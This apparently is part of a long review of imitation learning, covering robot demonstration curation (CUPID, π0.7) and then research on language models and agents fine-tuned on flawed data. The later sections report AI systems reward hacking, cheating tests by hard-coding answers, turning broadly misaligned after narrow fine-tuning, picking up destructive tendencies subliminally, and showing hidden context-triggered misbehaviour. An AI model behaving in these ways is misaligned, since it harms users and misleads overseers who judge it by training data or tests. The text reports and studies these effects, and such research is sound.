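Their method, CUPID, first trains a policy on all the demonstrations and lets it attempt the task, 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot. A successful attempt gets a return R of 1 and a failed one gets −1. The method then gives each demonstration a score:

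average over attempts of (R / H) × Σ I(a′, a)

H is the number of steps in an attempt. The sum runs over every action a′ in the attempt and every action a in the demonstration, and I(a′, a) estimates how much more likely the policy would be to take a′ if a had more weight in training. CUPID calculates this from the network's gradients, without retraining. A demonstration gains points if it made the actions in successful attempts more likely, and loses points if it did the same for failed ones. The researchers then discard the demonstrations with the lowest scores and train again.

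In simulation, Agia and colleagues used Mandlekar and colleagues' recordings from operators of varying skill. DemInf, a rival method that selects varied but predictable demonstrations, chose more of the skilled operators' data than CUPID did, yet policies trained on CUPID's selection did as well or better. Combining CUPID's score with a measure of demonstration quality gave the best results, and in three of five comparisons it beat a selection based on the true skill ratings.

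How much to discard depended on the task. For lifting a cube, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough. For the square nut, removing almost any of them lowered success, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that weaker operators' demonstrations could still help on that task. On a harder two-arm task, the combined method beat a published policy while using less than a third of the 300 demonstrations.

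Two experiments on a real robot show more clearly how a quality rating can mislead. In the first, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and moved it first. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on all the data slid the bin every time and always failed. After CUPID removed many of the sliding demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

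DemInf did not help because it rated the pick-up demonstrations lower for varying more. A human annotator might well have done the same, since sliding is quicker and neater and nothing in the recordings showed that the bin would later change. CUPID had an advantage because it used data from 25 attempts with the altered bin, which would also have helped a human decide which demonstrations to keep.

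In the second experiment, the robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing was on top and vertically if another book was. Both kinds of demonstration were competent and equally common. But the horizontal ones usually had a white background, so the policy learned to pull horizontally whenever the background was white, even if there was a book on top, which then fell. The policy succeeded 44% of the time. CUPID removed many of the horizontal demonstrations with a white background, and success rose to 84%. Scoring each demonstration from 1 to 5 would not have revealed the problem, because it came from the combination of demonstrations.

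On a third task, tying a knot around a cleat, low-quality demonstrations did seem to be the problem, and quality-based filters worked well. Agia and colleagues suggest that curation may help most when a task is complex and needs precision.

Fine-tuning π0 on two of these selections also gave better results than fine-tuning it on the full data. The selections came from much smaller models trained on a single task, which would reduce the compute needed to use the method. The result also suggests that π0's broad pre-training did not teach it to ignore poor demonstrations during fine-tuning.

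All the demonstrations in these experiments succeeded, so the experiments do not show how to treat failed ones. Developers using CUPID also have to decide how many demonstrations to remove.

If each recycling bin recording had been labelled "slide" or "pick up", someone who saw the robot fail could have asked for the other strategy without retraining it. π0.7's subtask descriptions could serve this purpose, but a quality score could not, because the sliding demonstrations might all have earned a 5.

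### What labels cannot do

The accuracy of a quality label depends on the annotator's judgement. Suppose 30% of segments contain a mistake. If annotators catch 80% of the mistakes and never mark a good segment as a mistake, 8% of the segments labelled "no mistake" still contain one. If they catch only half, 18% do. Ai and colleagues describe their own annotation as coarse. Annotators also can't see some flaws in a recording, such as a spoon grip that slips when a robot copies it.

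Labels help even less with a mistake that appears in every recording. Suppose demonstrators A and B always take the same wrong action at step 10. If the annotators don't notice, the best episodes get a 5, and a model asked for a 5 makes the mistake every time. If they do notice, they label every recording of step 10 as a mistake. The data then contain no correct example of that step, so the action of a model asked to avoid mistakes is a guess.

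A generalist can sometimes guess well because it has related data to draw on. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on folding shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, though its training data contained no examples of those arms folding laundry. Given generated images of the next goal, it succeeded about 80% of the time, roughly as often as experienced operators trying the task on those arms for the first time. It gripped the cloth from above, whereas operators of the smaller robot in the training data often tilted the gripper.

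The variety of the data seems to matter. Removing the 20% of robot data with the most diverse tasks made π0.7 much worse at short, unfamiliar tasks than removing a random 20% did. This result also appears only in a plot. It gives another reason to be cautious about discarding data, because filtering only by quality may remove the only example of something the robot will need.

Even the owners of a data set this large may not know what is missing from it. After π0.7 loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer by following step-by-step spoken instructions, the team searched its data at length for the source of the skill. They found two of their own episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some recordings from DROID.

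## Language-model agents trained on flawed examples

So far, we have assumed that a clone repeats a flaw only in situations like those where its demonstrators showed it. Language models are a good test of this assumption, because researchers can train one on flawed code and then ask it about anything. The usual training method, supervised fine-tuning, is behaviour cloning with pieces of text as the actions. The demonstrations may come from people or from another model, called the teacher.

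In these experiments, errors of skill, such as a missing input-length check, mostly reappear in similar code, but traits, such as a readiness to harm the user, can spread to conversations unrelated to code.

### Bugs copied from nearby code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that OpenAI's code-writing model Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the code it had to continue contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap grew with model size, although *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models still wrote more correct code overall. That paper attributes the gap to imitation. In the training data, more bugs tend to follow a bug, so a model that continues buggy code with another bug is predicting well. The same explanation fits Karvonen's chess model, which played worse after random opening moves.

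*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) found a much larger effect in four small models. Their success rate at finishing a function fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3% when the first part contained a potential bug. They did better, at 4–9%, when given no first part. Imitation may not explain the whole drop, since the models also had to work around the bug. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on code where programmers had often made mistakes, and found that 44% of the models' bugs were identical to past bugs in the same projects.

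Recent agents still copy flaws. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the existing code was. In 96 tasks, the agent wrote a new web application alongside finished ones that it did not need for the task. In another 20 pairs of tasks, it filled in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred. Similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one version of each pair than in the other.

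Insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure web applications by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with no neighbours. In the C and C++ projects, the rate at which agents wrote secure code was 35.4 points lower when the similar code was insecure than when it was secure. The second gap is larger partly because it combines the harm from a bad example with the help from a good one. The C and C++ tests included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so greater ability has not removed the problem.

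When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents found the vulnerability 69.9% of the time. When asked to explain the code instead, they attributed the flawed choice to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. Security warnings reduced the copying but did not stop it, and instructions to follow the existing style increased it.

The copying was also fairly specific. When neighbouring applications had flaws that could not occur in the new application, its security barely changed. It should have dropped more if the agents had inferred that they were working for a careless team and become careless in general.

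### When a narrow flaw spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a much broader effect, which they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. The researchers fine-tuned language models on programming requests that the assistant answered with insecure code, without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

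Two control data sets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Since the second control contained the same code as the harmful data set, the code alone could not explain the result.

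Taylor and colleagues found a similar effect in 2025 with *School of Reward Hacks*, a data set in which the assistant exploits the way its tasks are scored. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reproduced both results. Models trained on insecure code or reward hacking gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while models trained on closely matched harmless examples did not.

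One explanation is that the model learns what kind of assistant would write such answers. A simplified calculation shows why the user's request would matter. Suppose the model's initial odds that the assistant is malicious are 1 to 999, and that a malicious assistant writes insecure code without being asked ten times as often as a well-meaning one. Each insecure example multiplies the odds by ten, so the probability of malice reaches 50% after three examples and 99.9% after six. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would provide it, and the odds would not change.

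The mechanism resembles the one in the 20-step task, where a clone puts more weight on demonstrator B after a slip. However, fine-tuning does not literally apply Bayes' rule, and a merely incompetent assistant would also write insecure code. B's only flaw was slipping, whereas a language model's training data describes malicious people and what else they do.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. The secure-code control was also fine-tuned, so erosion from fine-tuning in general cannot be the whole explanation, and the content of the examples must matter.

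Harmless training data can also cause misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that a model trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, found that 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on odd aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. These rates are comparable to some that earlier studies reported for malicious data. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred malice, unless training on equally strange but harmless data gives a lower rate.

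Misalignment is also hard to measure. These studies typically use another language model to score answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. In *Position*, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that the resulting rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that a loss of ability can be counted as a change in behaviour. Two models with similar rates may also misbehave in quite different ways.

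*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but the researchers then noticed that the good and bad examples had different lengths. After matching the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. The basic effect has been replicated, but its size in any one experiment is weak evidence of how a model trained differently would behave.

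### Flaws that appear only in some contexts

Harmful examples usually make up a small share of real training data. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether ordinary examples dilute the effect of harmful ones. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient. All the poisoned recipes contained fish or seafood, and none of the safe ones did.

The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, as were 4.3% when a user asked about making quick money in the maritime industry. A faithful clone would have poisoned the fish recipes and behaved normally elsewhere, but this model had learned a broader kind of misbehaviour and a broader cue for it.

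Mixing insecure code with helpful conversations had a similar effect. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard conditions. When the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Training on helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better, and 10,000 of them reduced the rate with the Python format to 0.41%.

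The same kind of test changed the result of the teaching control. GPT-4.1 models trained on requested insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers put the questions in a prompt about preparing class materials, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with this prompt. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%. So the user's request limits how far the flaw spreads, but does not always stop it from spreading.

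### Traits that do not show in the data

A model can also pick up a trait from data that contain no visible trace of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes their experiment. Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. This student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way.

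The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. A likely reason is that whatever changes a teacher's preference also slightly changes the numbers it writes. If the student has the same initial weights, training it to match those numbers moves its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, so it acquires the preference too.

Gisler and colleagues used paraphrases of ordinary sentences instead of numbers, and discarded any paraphrase that another model judged unfaithful to the original. A student model trained on paraphrases from a teacher model that favoured dolphins still chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student of a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was 18.1 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tested.

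Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) extended the test to agents in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting files or closing accounts, and had it write 400 plans for safe tasks. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe", then trained a student on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on plans from two other teachers, one that had learned unrelated tasks and one that had learned the same tasks with reversible actions.

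The table shows how the students handled ambiguous problems, such as a suspicious account, when they could investigate before acting.

| Agent | Destructive action first | Episode ends in destruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of teacher trained on unrelated tasks | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of teacher trained on reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of destructive teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

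The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because those teachers learned the same tasks in the same format. The effect varied greatly between training runs. In a simpler test, where agents chose an action without investigating, three students of destructive teachers acted destructively on 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

The filter itself may have passed on some information. It removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but almost none of the other teachers', so the surviving plans covered an unusual selection of tasks. Someone checking the remaining plans one by one would find nothing wrong. This selection cannot be the only cause, because the effect persisted in larger models whose plans mostly passed the filter.

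*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the effect is general. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In the paper's experiments with open models, subliminal learning was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also usually required the same system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, in training and testing. In one case, a student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the training prompt but in 12.9% with an empty one. Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their result might not hold for full fine-tuning.

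Where subliminal learning does occur, the filters and quality labels from the previous section offer little protection, because an annotator would have no reason to mark down a list of numbers or a faithful paraphrase. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much each training example contributed to the trait, much as CUPID scores robot demonstrations. In one model, their best method identified the data behind a preference for dogs fairly well but did much worse for elephants.

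Their most effective filter ignored the individual numbers on which teachers with different preferences would disagree. Finding those numbers requires building the other teachers, which is hard for a developer who doesn't know what trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes the same limitation in other defences. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly.

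### Asking for the flaw during training

The teaching control suggests a remedy. If insecure code reveals less about the assistant when a user has asked for it, developers could add such requests to flawed data. Two groups developed this idea at the same time in 2025 and called it inoculation prompting. They train the model with an instruction to produce the flaw, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

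Tan and colleagues first trained a model on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every example. When tested without that instruction, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. They then trained models on examples of insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, with an instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. Adding this instruction during training greatly reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions in all three cases.

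Their explanation is that the instruction makes the flaw less surprising, so training does less to change the model's behaviour in general. The instruction stopped the trait from spreading but didn't remove the error of skill, and the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent.

Training with an instruction that describes the error can also reduce how much of it a model learns. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model entirely on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. When they added an instruction to pass only that test, the trained model wrote more correct programs and cheated less than when they trained it without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also wrote more correct programs than before training. Wichers and colleagues think it learned to follow instructions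 and write valid code from the cheating examples.

They also tested a false shortcut like the brake light that misled the driving clone. In the restaurant reviews they used, every mention of ambience came with a high rating. Telling the model about this pattern during training recovered most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost to the shortcut.

Inoculation resembles a quality label because both add text to the input that explains a flaw. But π0.7's training data contained good and bad demonstrations with different labels, so the model could learn which labels go with good work. With inoculation, every example may contain the flaw and the same instruction. An ideal model would learn from such data only how to act when the instruction is present, so the method relies on what the model learned before fine-tuning to guide it when the instruction is absent. Using the same instruction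 throughout saves the work of labelling each example, but the method would not help a robot that has never seen the right action.

The method has several other weaknesses:

- **The developer must know about the flaw.** The instruction has to describe it, and small changes in wording can matter. In a test on excessive agreement with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".
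- **The original model must be able to show the flaw on request.** Instructions that draw out more of the flaw before training usually work better. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such instructions often fail to produce the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the model refuses harmful requests.
- **Longer training may weaken it.** Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this in two of their four settings. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation also made the model more willing to misbehave when a user asked it to.

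Dubiński and colleagues found that the flaw can also return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. When asked its name in that format, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Most models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never gave that answer once the instruction was removed. When the researchers put it back, the rate was close to 100%. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many cases.

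Training on flawed answers caused less misalignment when the model had written those answers itself. After GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, the training instruction led it to give misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the training data itself, and 21.6% of the time if another model had.

### Successful episodes with bad habits

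Demonstrators' lack of skill is again a problem when agents work over many steps. A coding agent may read files, run commands and edit code dozens of times before it submits a solution. Developers often keep only the episodes whose final code passes the tests for training, but those episodes can still include a long and clumsy search.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found that a small share of flawed training episodes can considerably reduce an agent's performance. Some of their agents solved problems but repeated the same command or read one chunk of a file after another along the way. The researchers removed any episode with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file reads. These episodes made up only 3.6% of the data for their larger model, but leaving them in lowered the share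 of problems the model solved from 40.0% to 36.4%.

Long loops contribute many nearly identical training steps, and behaviour cloning trains the model on all of them. A model whose input includes its own history may also learn that the most likely action after several file reads is another file read.

Lauffer and colleagues also addressed compounding errors. A language-model agent's errors build up in its input too, because the input includes the agent's own earlier messages. The researchers compared students' histories with an expert's and found that the differences grew as episodes went on.

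Their remedy, on-policy expert corrections, adapts DAgger to coding agents:

1. The student starts the task and works for a random number of steps, up to 30.
2. A stronger model takes over, with the student's history as its own, and finishes the task.
3. The researchers keep the episode if the final code passes the tests and it contains no long repetition.
4. The student trains only on the expert's steps.

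DAgger asks the expert for one action in each situation the student reaches. In this method, the expert finishes the episode, so the tests can show whether its advice worked. The method lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee, partly because the expert's later steps lead away from situations the student would reach alone.

The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the student had already trained on 2,000 of its episodes.

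| Additional training | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert episodes | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert episodes | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert episodes | 40.0% |
| Corrections, also copying the student's steps | 31.8% |

With about the same number of training episodes, the student solved 20 more problems when the episodes included corrections than when it learned from expert episodes alone. Some of this difference could be due to chance, but a smaller student also improved more with corrections. In the last row, copying the student's own steps removed nearly all the benefit, even though every episode ended in success.

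Training the larger student only on its own successful attempts made it much worse. Russo's guarantee does not rule this out because it applies to exact conditioning on success, and a real model trained on limited data may copy a habit better than it copies the reason for success. In a post about *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer concludes that passing the tests is not enough to make an episode good training data.

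*JudgeMix* (2026) takes a related approach. An expert suggests what to do in situations that arise when the student takes part in an episode, including those that follow errors. Training gives less weight to steps where the student's own action was already valid, so the student doesn't have to imitate the expert's style where it doesn't need help.

### What to do with failed episodes

*FailForge* (2026) reports that most systems for training coding agents discard failed episodes. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, warns that discarding them can remove the examples that teach an agent to diagnose and recover from problems. π0's developers made the same argument about robots that never see a dropped object during training.

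The label "failed" can also be wrong. *Terminal-World* (2026) had four language models review 300 episodes that had failed automatic checks. They judged that the agent had completed the task in 63% to 70% of the episodes, depending on the model. The judges may have been too lenient, but if they were even roughly right, training a model to avoid everything in a failed episode would penalise a lot of good work. The paper found that such training gave worse results than leaving those episodes out.

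One alternative is to judge individual steps. *SWE-Lego* (2026) keeps the whole episode as input but does not train the model to reproduce steps that caused an error message, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The model still learns from the steps that corrected those mistakes. This raised performance by more than two points. The method resembles π0.7's mistake labels, but it misses mistakes that don't trigger an error message. *FailForge* argues that the step responsible for a failure is often hard to identify in a large repository, because its effects may appear much later.

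*GeoDisaster* (2026), which trains teams of agents to analyse disasters, replaces faulty steps in the training examples with corrected ones. It argues that agents learn to tolerate violations if they copy successful episodes in which one agent broke a rule and another made up for it. This tolerance would start as a flaw in skill, but it could do more harm in an unfamiliar situation where no other agent repairs the damage.

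Another option is to select episodes by how the agent worked. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) keeps failed attempts that show sound investigation and recovery, and drops successful ones that used leaked answers or got around the rules. The emergent misalignment experiments give another reason to drop the cheating episodes, since reward hacking is one of the narrow flaws that can lead to broader misalignment.

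*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compared selecting training episodes by the agent's behaviour with selecting them by outcome, for agents whose task was to train other language models. Selecting by behaviour gave an overall score of 30.66, compared with 26.13 for selecting by outcome. Selecting by outcome improved results in eight of the 12 test settings, compared with seven for selecting by behaviour, but the agent trained this way never completed a training run in two settings. The agent trained on well-behaved episodes completed at least one run in every setting.
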